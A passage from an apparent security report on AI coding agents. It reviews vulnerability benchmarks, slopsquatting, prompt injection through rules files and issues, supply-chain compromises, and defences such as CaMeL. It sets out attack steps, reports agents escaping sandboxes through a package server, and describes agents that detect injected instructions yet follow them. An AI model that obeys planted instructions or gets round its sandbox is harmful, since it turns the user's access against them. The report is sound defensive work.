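In SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, agents add features to large existing projects. Each of its 186 tasks is based on a real change that repaired a security flaw. The researchers went back to the version before the repair, removed the whole affected feature, and asked an agent to write it again. The agent got a general reminder to consider security but no hint of the particular danger. One set of tests checked that the feature worked, and another, based on the tests that came with the original repair, checked for the flaw.

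SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the best agent at writing working code, produced a working feature in 57.0% of tasks and one that was also secure in 11.8%. Roughly four in five of its working features were insecure.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has since run newer models on a 200-task version. The table combines results from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) with those from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

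| Model and coding tool | Reported (2026) | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
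| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The improvement since February is large, but more than half of the best models' working code still failed the security tests. The order of the last three is uncertain because Compagna ran each pair once per task, and Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty in a score at two or three percentage points.

Compagna also removed solutions that a model had remembered from training or looked up. With those included, Opus 5 scored 46.4% for security instead of 32.4%, and Fable 5.1 scored 41.3%. A remembered fix may be secure, but it doesn't show how well the model will do on a bank's private software. The model might have solved some of those tasks unaided, though, so its real ability lies between the two scores.

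Current models can sometimes work out an unstated authorisation rule. One task concerned the error log of Home Assistant, software for controlling household devices. The original code let anyone on the network read the log without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code, found that the method used to serve the log bypassed the login check, and wrote a version that required a login. No other pair that Endor Labs tested did this.

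The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, another security vendor, gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models over four years and says that the rate has not changed. The best model in its summer tests, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) adds that models passed only 15% of tests for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser. Veracode's flat average is compatible with Endor Labs' rising top scores because it includes many models that a bank would not choose for this work, and Veracode's summer leader is older than the models that did best in September. An institution that lets staff choose any coding model will get results closer to Veracode's average.

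### Asking for secure code

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code, but experiments differ in how much they find it helps. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) had two coding tools generate 400 web applications, some with a fixed paragraph of security requirements in the prompt. The paragraph cut reported security findings by about a third with both tools. But tools may add security features by installing third-party packages, and flaws in those packages do not show up in the generated code.

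When Zhao and colleagues told an AI agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of features that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had the agent identify the likely weaknesses first, that share was 14.5%, and the share of features that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. In *Broken by Default* (2026), security instructions reduced the average vulnerability rate by four percentage points, to 60.8%.

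These results are not directly comparable, because the number of findings can fall by a third while most applications still have at least one. A standing security instruction takes almost no effort to add, so a bank may as well include one, but it should not count the instruction as a control.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI

Benchmarks use artificial requests, so flaws in released software are also useful evidence. Georgia Tech SSLab, a university security laboratory, looks for such flaws in public vulnerability records. *About Vibe Security Radar* explains that the lab's software finds the change that repaired a flaw, uses the project's history to find the change that introduced it, and checks that earlier change for an AI tool's signature, such as a credit to the tool as co-author. An LLM then judges whether the earlier change caused the flaw.

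Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the laboratory scanned 46,831 records and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six such disclosures in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives one vulnerability in 600, which understates AI's share because only 24% of the records came with a repair that the software could trace, and many AI tools leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register that the true number was probably five to ten times higher than the laboratory could detect. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he gives the example of OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, though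 only about 20 of those advisories carry clear signs of AI.

The monthly rise is also a poor measure of quality, because programmers were using AI for more of their code. The number of AI-written flaws would have risen even if each line had become safer. The tracker also doesn't cover private software, which includes most of what a bank writes for itself. It does show that AI-written flaws, including some serious ones, reach released products.

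### The comparison with human programmers

None of this shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that people had first written insecurely, so the original programmers would have scored zero for security on SusVibes. Comparing that zero with Fable 5.1's 37.4% is unfair to people, because other programmers, or the same ones on another day, would have avoided some of those mistakes.

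Chen, Huang and colleagues argue in *SecureVibeBench* that older benchmarks cannot fairly compare AI agents with people because they do not recreate the situations in which people introduce flaws. Their benchmark recreates these situations with 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects. It gives the agent the same task as the person, but includes only tasks in which the person introduced a flaw.

A fair comparison of the security of code written by agents and programmers would choose its tasks before anyone had attempted them. Both groups would get the same description, the same existing code and the same chance to run tests. Assessors would then attack the code without knowing who had written it. The comparison would also use code at the same stage, rather than set an agent's first draft against a programmer's reviewed work. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that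 benchmark studies typically have no matched human baseline.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which 44 professional developers wrote code that used security functions, both with and without Copilot. It reports that Copilot helped them write working code, but that nobody produced a fully secure solution either way. Because the same people worked in both conditions, differences in skill between developers don't distort the comparison. The experiment tested an assistant that helps a programmer, and an agent that works alone may do better or worse.

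The largest comparisons look at public projects, and in most of them the agents' code does slightly better on security than people's. Kraishan compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people, all from December 2024 to July 2025. An automated search of the added code flagged at least one suspicious security pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Hard-coded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the people's.

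The agents differed from each other more than they differed from people. The search flagged 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests and 9.5% of Claude Code's, though Claude Code's were about eight times as long as the others', which left more room for mistakes. Projects reversed 6.1% of the changes they accepted from Codex within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Devin.

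Kraishan calls these patterns "smells" because the search could not show whether anyone could exploit them. A greater weakness for a bank is that none of the eight pattern types covers missing authorisation. A missing check is much harder for a program to find than a password in the code. Agents may also have received the easier tasks.

Two other studies cover all bugs, not just security flaws. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that AI-written changes came immediately before bug fixes less often than chance would predict. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), however, found more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI-generated code than in human-written code.

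On this evidence, a bank has no good reason to assume that an agent's code is worse than its own programmers' code, or to exempt it from the same checks. The number of changes may matter more than the difference in quality. At Kraishan's rates, a team that makes 100 changes a month by hand would expect about five with a suspicious pattern. If agents let the team make 300, it would expect about nine, even though each change is less likely to have one.

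### AI that finds and repairs flaws

AI models are also good at finding vulnerabilities, including those in their own code. *Broken by Default* used a mathematical solver to prove that flaws in AI-written code were exploitable, by finding inputs that would trigger them. When asked to review their own flawed code, the models identified 70 of 89 flaws (78.7%). They could evidently recognise most of the flaws they had failed to avoid while writing, so a separate review by a model, even the same one, is worthwhile.

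Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests how well models find and patch security bugs. In early November, the leading model scored 80.4% at $3.66 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at $0.05 per test. Both small insurers and small criminal groups can afford these prices.

Software makers already use AI to find vulnerabilities at scale. ASD (2026) describes MDASH, a Microsoft system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that they are exploitable. Microsoft says MDASH helped researchers find flaws in Windows networking and login components. Microsoft's June 2026 release contained 206 security patches, its largest on record, though ASD does not say how many of those flaws AI had found. Financial companies have also built such tools, including Capital One's vulnhunter and Visa's VVAH, according to the security newsletter tl;dr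 sec.

Results are weaker when tests penalize false alarms. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* gives each model a single score based on how many real flaws it finds in application code and how many of its reports are correct. The top model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 35.58. A bank that uses a model to scan a whole application is giving it a similar task, and staff will have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

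ASD warns that attackers can use the same tools, so defenders benefit only if they adopt them at least as quickly and can act on what the tools find. APRA found slow patching, so some institutions would struggle to fix the flaws in time.

### Review under strain

Every repair is a change to software, so it joins the same queue for review and release as the new features that agents write. That queue can get long. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to one of Anthropic's own projects within a few weeks. A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need about 1,700 hours to read them all, roughly a working year.

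Reviewing AI-generated code now costs far more than generating it. Fable 5.1's run on the Endor Labs benchmark cost $672, according to Compagna. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates that reviewing the results would take about $7,800 worth of people's time, because nobody can tell which changes are secure without reading them all. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells an alternative to manual review, but review would still cost far more than generation if the estimate were halved.

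A bank whose programmers triple their output has to hire reviewers, let changes wait, or accept quicker reviews. Quicker reviews are the most tempting option because nothing visibly goes wrong at first, but they weaken the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. If a programmer only skims an agent's code and the approver skims it too, the bank's records will show that two people approved code that neither read properly.

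Careful review can also miss vulnerabilities. The flaws SusVibes is based on had all entered established projects despite whatever review those projects did.

### What scanning and testing catch

Static scanners, such as Semgrep, examine code without running it. They are good at finding database queries built by joining pieces of text, keys left in the code and outdated encryption, and they can check every change within minutes. They also raise false alarms. An early version of one of Kraishan's search patterns flagged ordinary lines of code as a file-access flaw, which inflated the count about 150-fold.

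Scanners also miss many flaws. *Broken by Default* ran six industry scanners on its AI-written code, and together they missed 97.8% of the flaws that the solver had proved. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. The miss rate for all vulnerabilities may differ, because a solver is best at proving certain kinds, such as arithmetic results too large for the space set aside for them.

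A dependency scanner compares the packages a program uses with lists of known flaws. It can catch flaws in packages that a coding tool installs to meet a security request, but not flaws that nobody has reported yet.

Testers can find other flaws by running the program and attacking it. For the payee search, a tester would log in as one customer and try to see another's payees. This test catches the missing authorisation check, which a static scanner and an ordinary functional test would probably miss. The bank can run it automatically on every later version.

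Such a test is useful only if it checks the right rule. If the agent that wrote the search also writes the tests, it may leave the same rule out of both, and the search will pass. Someone who knows the business has to specify that customers may see only their own payees, and whether those include the payees on a joint account.

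## Attacks on coding agents and their software supply chain

A coding agent installs packages, reads other people's projects and runs commands long before there is anything to test. An attacker who takes control at that stage can act with the developer's own access. Testing the finished code happens too late to protect the machine where the agent writes it.

Unlike the claims agent, which has four tools, a typical coding agent has a command line, which lets it do almost anything its user can do on that computer. A bank programmer's computer usually holds source code and access tokens for the code repository and the cloud accounts where the bank tests and runs its software. The agent also reads a lot of untrusted content, since fixing one bug may involve reading a stranger's bug report, a web page and the code of an open-source library. It therefore meets all three of Willison's conditions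 for data theft, and it can also change the bank's software.

Attackers can register a package under a name that a model has invented, plant instructions in a project that a coding agent reads, or compromise the coding tool or one of its dependencies.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either. Models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist, which an attacker can exploit in four steps:

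1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and notes which of the packages they name are missing from the registry.
2. He publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model produces the same name.
4. The developer or the agent installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Until the attacker publishes the package, the model's mistake is harmless because the installation fails and the agent can try something else. Afterwards the package exists, so the installation succeeds without an error, and checking that the package exists is no defence.

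*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The study found 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. None did better than the best commercial model of 2024, which invented 3.59%. However, DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, now did about as well as the commercial ones. The models answered without tools, so an agent that searches the registry before choosing a package may invent fewer.

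About six months after the test, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, or about 1%. One of the 25 carried malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. If a bank's programmers made 10,000 similar requests a month, 215 to 339 of the answers would include an invented package at the measured rates. Only two to four would include a registered one, assuming that names invented often and names invented rarely are equally likely to be registered.

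An attacker could improve those odds by choosing names carefully. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could compromise customers of several AI companies. More than half of these names differ from a real package's name by one character, so a reviewer could easily miss them. Churilov estimates that searching for such names would cost about $1,160.

### Instructions planted in a project

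If a coding agent reads an attacker's text and acts on it, the attacker does not need to wait for the model to make a mistake. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) distinguishes three places in a project where an attacker can put such text: configuration files that the harness loads automatically, documentation, and source code.

The configuration files include rules files, which instruct an agent on how to write a project's code. According to *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a harness typically builds the first prompt by joining the vendor's instructions, the rules and the user's request. Text that an attacker puts in a rules file therefore reaches the model among the instructions it is supposed to follow.

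Suppose a programmer at a bank downloads a free library to find out why it keeps failing. The library's rules file contains an instruction for the agent to run a set-up command before reviewing any code. The harness loads the file when the programmer opens the project, and the model outputs a request to run the command. If the programmer has turned off confirmations, or approves this request among dozens of others, the command runs with the programmer's access.

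*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews a test of this method, AIShellJack, in which between 41% and 84% of 314 different attacks succeeded, depending on the coding tool. Anthropic measured a much lower rate, 7.03%, for single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding. The older test used weaker models, and its attacks used a file that the tools treated as trusted, so neither figure is a good estimate for a bank that runs a current model on unfamiliar projects.

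Attackers can also put instructions in an issue, a bug report that anyone can file on a public project. If the agent that reads the issue also holds a token for the bank's private repositories, the instructions can direct it to copy private code into a public reply. According to the same review, such a token typically gives access to every repository it covers, without the developer having to confirm each file.

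Some attacks on coding agents bypass the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent them. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed a flaw in the software behind its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once the user opened the project and agreed to trust it.

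Attackers can combine these methods. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports high success rates in using text in rules files to make agents name packages that do not exist. An attacker can then publish a package under one of those names, and the rules file need not contain any obviously dangerous command. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises a simpler attempt outside the laboratory, which the security company Forever Security described in October 2026. An instruction file found in a Downloads folder contained text meant to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, install a malicious package.

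### Compromised tools and packages

In July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the code went out automatically in version 1.84.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the attacker designed the code to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, but a syntax error stopped it from working. The attacker's mistake protected customers after the release process failed to stop the code.

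A month later, an attack succeeded against Nx, a free tool for building software that is installed about six million times a week. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to an automated check on the titles of proposed changes. The check pasted each title into a command, so an attacker could run commands by putting them in a title, much as in SQL injection. The attackers used this to steal the token that Nx needed to publish packages, and on 26 August they published malicious versions that stayed on npm for four hours.

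The malware searched each machine for credentials and posted them publicly in the victim's own GitHub account. It also tried to use AI tools already on the machine for some of the search, with their permission prompts switched off. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, found that this worked in hundreds of cases, though the AI providers' safeguards sometimes blocked it. Wiz also found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data. An attacker then used leaked tokens to publish over 5,500 private repositories belonging to more than 400 users and organisations.

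Nx was hit again in May 2026. Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, describes how a contributor to Nx installed a package for another project 77 minutes after attackers published a malicious version of it. That project's settings were meant to block anything less than seven days old, but its version of the package manager did not support this setting and ignored it without warning. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub token.

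A week later, attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension, in the contributor's name. Nx did not require a second person to approve the release. A maintainer happened to read a routine notification email and removed the extension from Microsoft's marketplace after about 17 minutes. It stayed on a second marketplace for 36 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations, and Hsu could not yet explain the gap.

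One of the affected machines belonged to a GitHub employee whose editor updated the extension automatically. Attackers took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), GitHub said it had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside those repositories.

On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, distributed a tampered copy of the extension for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. This lasted about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The tampered copy added the attackers' login key to the user's computer and tried to open a route for them to log in. Cursor said this second step failed on most Mac and Windows machines because it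 needed administrator rights.

*Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (CyberSec24, 2026) reports that the attackers started by obtaining an access key held by Fireworks AI, a supplier Cursor used to train and run models. The key opened a store of old coding-agent sessions, some of which still contained API credentials. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attackers used these credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems, where they found the credential that let them place the tampered copy on the marketplace's servers. To investigate incidents, a bank needs records of what its agents read and did, but it has to strip credentials from those records before storing them.

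### From a developer's machine to production

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a breach at an unnamed organisation during the 2025 Nx compromise, which shows how far an attacker can get from a single laptop. A bank could have the same weak points if it releases software through an automated pipeline, which builds and tests each change, then installs it in the production systems that customers use. The table lists each step of the breach beside a check that should stop it at a bank.

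| Stage | What happened | Check at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine | An editor plugin triggered an update, which ran the malware | Turn off automatic updates and install only approved versions |
| Credentials | The malware stole the developer's GitHub token | Keep lasting tokens off the machine, and limit each token to a few repositories |
| Code repository | Attackers used a hacking tool to extract a service account's credentials from the pipeline | Require a second person to approve changes to the pipeline, and raise an alert when one appears |
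| Pipeline to cloud | The service account obtained temporary keys to production | Have production accept requests only from the approved release process |
| Production | The pipeline's role had enough power to create a new administrator | Let that role update existing software but not create roles |

The attackers went from a stolen token to full administrator rights in less than 72 hours. They copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the victim's internal repositories public. The victim detected them three days after the initial compromise. Stopping them at any of the five stages would have blocked this route. The last check is especially valuable because it works even if the bank has missed the attack at every earlier stage.

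Attackers can skip most of these stages if the malicious package becomes part of the bank's own application, because the pipeline will then deploy their code to production in an ordinary release. The person approving the release therefore has to check which packages have changed as well as the code the agent wrote.

### Registries, versions and credentials

A bank can run its own registry of approved packages and block access to the public ones. If a coding agent invents a package name, the installation then fails, even if an attacker has registered that name on a public registry. This works only if approval involves some judgement. If the bank's registry automatically copies in any public package that a developer requests, it will copy in the attacker's package too.

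Pinning protects a bank if a package it has already approved is later released in a malicious new version. The project keeps a file listing the exact version of each package, usually with a hash, a short value calculated from the package's contents. If the contents change, the hash no longer matches and the installation fails. A coding agent can edit this file, so someone has to review its changes.

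Pinning a plugin to a specific version also requires the software to check that the code it receives matches that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed in September 2026, in which Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it.

A seven-day wait before installing new versions would have kept out the malicious copies of Nx (available for four hours), Nx Console (36 minutes) and the Claude Code extension (11 hours), provided that the wait covered editor extensions and the attackers could not falsify the release date. But it would also delay urgent security fixes, and APRA has already criticised slow patching. A bank needs a faster route for these fixes, in which somebody confirms that each one is genuine.

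Some malicious packages will still get through, so the bank should have agents install packages and run code in a sandbox, an isolated build environment that it deletes after the task. The sandbox should hold no personal files or production credentials and connect only to the services the task needs. Google Cloud also recommends package managers that block installation scripts. Blocking these scripts would have stopped the malware in the Nx packages of August 2025, but not the malicious editor extensions of 2026, which ran when the editor loaded them. The bank should also protect its registry, because OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes through a package server.

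Credentials are safest where the agent can't read them. Software outside the agent's isolated environment can hold a token and attach it to approved requests, so malware inside that environment can't copy it. A simpler method is to have a password manager supply the token for one command at a time. Nx had this practice before May 2026 but did not check that everyone followed it, and the attackers stole the token of a contributor who had not followed it.

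Hiding a token from a coding agent prevents theft but not misuse, because an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the software that holds the token. The token should therefore let the agent propose changes but not approve or release them.

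## Controls that limit what a compromised agent can do

An access token that lets a coding agent propose changes but not release them protects a bank even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. Such controls are designed on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Better models and classifiers reduce how often attacks succeed, while limits in the harness and the systems behind it reduce what the attacker gains.

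*Your agent detected the attack and ran it anyway* (Churchill, 2026) describes HarnessRisk, a benchmark of 128 cases that hid hostile instructions in material an agent had to work with. Between 12.6% and 80.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the harness. Some set-ups detected the attack in more than 90% of runs and were still compromised. A detector protects an institution only if ordinary code blocks the action when the detector detects an attack.

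An instruction to the model is not a dependable limit either. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on this problem, citing security specialists Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute. They argue that an agent told to show users only what they are cleared to see will reveal more if someone persuades it to. They recommend applying the user's permissions when the system retrieves the data, before any record reaches the model's context.

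### Permissions, identity and credentials

In September 2026, ASD added several controls for agents to its Information Security Manual, a catalogue of recommended security measures. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools and permissions its purpose requires. When the agent calls a tool for somebody, the call should require both that person's permission and the agent's own permission for the task.

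This rule addresses the confused deputy problem. Under it, the insider who got an update agent to delete firewall logs would have failed, because he had no right to delete them himself. The main drawback is the time developers must spend working out which permissions each task needs. The agent will also stop on tasks that nobody foresaw.

ASD also recommends a separate identity for each agent and a register that lists its owner, purpose, credentials, tools and the data it can reach. With separate identities, an insurer could shut down its claims agent without stopping its email agent. In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies add that institutions should regularly compare the register with the agents running and refuse access to any agent missing from it. But someone has to keep the register accurate, and APRA has found that institutions struggle to list even their ordinary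 information assets.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, although a thief who also holds a refresh token can keep obtaining new ones. ASD prefers credentials that are issued when needed and not shared between programs. The institution then depends on the issuing system, and every agent stops if that system fails. Short-lived credentials do not protect against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent uses its own valid credential.

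Checking authorisation for every action stops an agent from relying on an outdated decision. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that a central service approve or refuse each request as it arrives. In their scenario of the compromised scheduling component, such a service would have refused calls that relied on permissions stored at start-up. Each check adds a short delay, and the central service is another system that must not fail.

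The same check can cover the day's total payments as well as identity. The claims agent's $2,000 limit applies to each payment, so an attacker whose text works on the agent could put it in 100 invoices for $1,400 each and collect $140,000. If the payment system also stopped automatic payments at $20,000 a day, the attacker would get 14 payments, or $19,600, before an employee had to review any more. After a storm, however, honest claims would reach the cap by mid-morning and the rest would have to wait.

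### Isolation, outward channels and logs

Isolation keeps a hijacked agent away from systems it does not need. The agent runs in a sandbox, and the institution puts high-risk agents on separate parts of its network. The Frontier Model Forum classes sandboxing among the established controls available to any company that runs agents, and as deterministic, meaning that it does not depend on how a model responds. Each connection the institution allows is still a possible way out, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server. Blocking connections that staff want reduces this risk but makes agents less useful.

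Restricting how an agent sends data out can prevent theft even after the agent has read something it should not have. Limiting it to a list of approved websites is a weak control. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft Teams address, and the attack on Superhuman used a Google Form. A stronger control also restricts what the agent can send. The claims agent could be limited to filling in the claim number, decision and amount in a fixed letter, so it could not include another customer's policy. Customers with unusual questions would then get a standard reply or wait for an employee.

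Logs record an attack but do not block it, and an attacker who can edit them can hide what he did. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. ASD recommends recording every tool call, external request and output centrally. The May guidance also recommends recording what information the agent retrieved, which would help an investigator find the doctored invoice behind a payment. These records grow quickly, and the agencies concede that much of the material is repetitive and hard to search. The records may also include customer data, which the institution must then protect.

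A log is more useful if somebody can act on it in time. In its July advice after the Hugging Face incident, ASD (2026) suggested live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt an agent. The halt has to work outside the model, for example by cancelling the agent's credentials, because a hijacked agent may not stop when instructed to.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

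All these controls let the model decide what to do after it has read an attacker's text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designs in which, once an agent has read untrusted content, that content cannot trigger any consequential action.

In the simplest of these patterns, the model translates a customer's request into one of a few approved actions and never sees the results, so text in those results cannot steer it. This suits a bank chatbot that freezes cards or orders new ones, but such a chatbot could not explain a strange transaction.

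Another pattern gives each document to a separate, isolated model that may return only a restricted answer. The insurer's agent for choosing builders could have a separate model read each quote and report only the price and the scope of work, which ordinary code would then compare. The builder who claimed to be the insurer's first choice could distort the reading of his own quote but not of his rivals' quotes, and the restricted answer would have no field for his claim.

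Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision. The claims agent has all three. Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, this rule covers payments as well as data theft. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads outside email and posts to a company's public website could publish an attacker's false announcement without touching any private data.

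### CaMeL

The best-known design of this type is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later extension, traces CaMeL to Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models and to information-flow tracking, a traditional computer security technique that follows where each piece of data came from.

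Suppose an employee of the insurer asks an assistant to pay Harbour Plumbing's invoice for claim 4417. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools. It does not receive the invoice.
2. The planning model writes a short program that sets out the whole task, in a restricted form of the Python language.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
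4. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a number.
5. The interpreter tags every value with its origin. If the program calculates something from a tagged value, the result keeps the tag.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the insurer's security policies, which are also ordinary code. It can then allow the call or block it.

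A simplified plan might look like this:

```python
invoice = read_invoice(claim=4417)
amount = ask_quarantined("Total charged, in dollars", invoice)
account = supplier_account("Harbour Plumbing")
pay(account, amount)
```

Now suppose the invoice contains a hidden note with instructions to pay another account and email a copy of the customer's policy. The planning model never reads the note. The quarantined model reads it but cannot send email, and the account number comes from the insurer's own supplier list. The note can therefore change only the amount, perhaps from $1,400 to $9,400. Because the amount is tagged as coming from the invoice, a rule can block the payment if it exceeds the quote that the insurer approved.

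### What CaMeL guarantees

If CaMeL's interpreter works correctly and the employee's request is honest, text in the invoice cannot add a tool call or rewrite the plan. This guarantee holds regardless of how well either model resists injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the part about data mathematically: changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that the system recognises as trusted.

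An example in *The LLMbda Calculus* also shows how much the protection depends on the policy. An agent sends a message to an address it found in an untrusted email. The policy requires the subject and body to be trusted, so an injected instruction cannot change either. But it allows an untrusted address, so an attacker could redirect the message to himself. An institution has to decide for each tool which values outsiders may influence, and an omission in those rules is a security flaw.

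ASD's manual now recommends that institutions treat external content as untrusted even after processing, an approach close to CaMeL's tagging, and prevent it from changing permissions, approval requirements or the system's instructions. Any good harness can protect permissions and approval requirements with ordinary code. Protecting the instructions is harder once a model has read hostile text. A design in which the planner never reads external content comes closest to meeting the recommendation.

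### What CaMeL costs and leaves out

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also says CaMeL was far more secure than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching.

The loss may be larger in a bank than in AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating planning from reading cannot work when the untrusted data specify the steps. If an employee asks an assistant to "do what the customer's letter asks", the planner cannot write the program without reading the letter. The employee can read it and state the task herself, but then she does much of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

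CaMeL also does not ensure that facts from untrusted sources are true. The quarantined model may report a false amount or summarise a letter misleadingly. If the plan is to pay when the damage is covered, an attacker who can change the reported cause of the damage can control whether the insurer pays, even though the plan itself is unchanged. A policy can catch some of these cases by requiring a second source for the fact, but it cannot help when the claimant is the only source.

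Several later designs relax or extend CaMeL. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, CaMeL writes the whole plan at the start, while the planner in Fides chooses one action at a time based on a history that excludes unsafe content. Planning step by step makes it easier to respond to unexpected results. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* applies the separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the setting in which Anthropic measured some of its highest attack success rates.

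*Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with injections that pass between agents. For example, an injection in a database can pass through the agent that reads it to a second agent that acts on the first agent's answer. The insurer's deciding agent faced this problem with the summary of the doctored invoice.

CaMeL checks its policies while the plan runs, so it may not detect a forbidden payment until halfway through a task. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan before it runs. It uses temporal logic, a mathematical language for describing order and time, which could express a rule that every payment must follow a check of the cover. It can also express liveness, the requirement that something eventually happens, such as the customer receiving a notice.

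No mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the split into two models when the security company Sophos published *Inside the lethal trifecta* (no later than May 2026). A bank that wants either design will probably have to build much of it and write the policies itself. That is realistic for a repetitive task like settling claims, where the plan hardly changes, but much less realistic for a general office assistant.

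### Human approval

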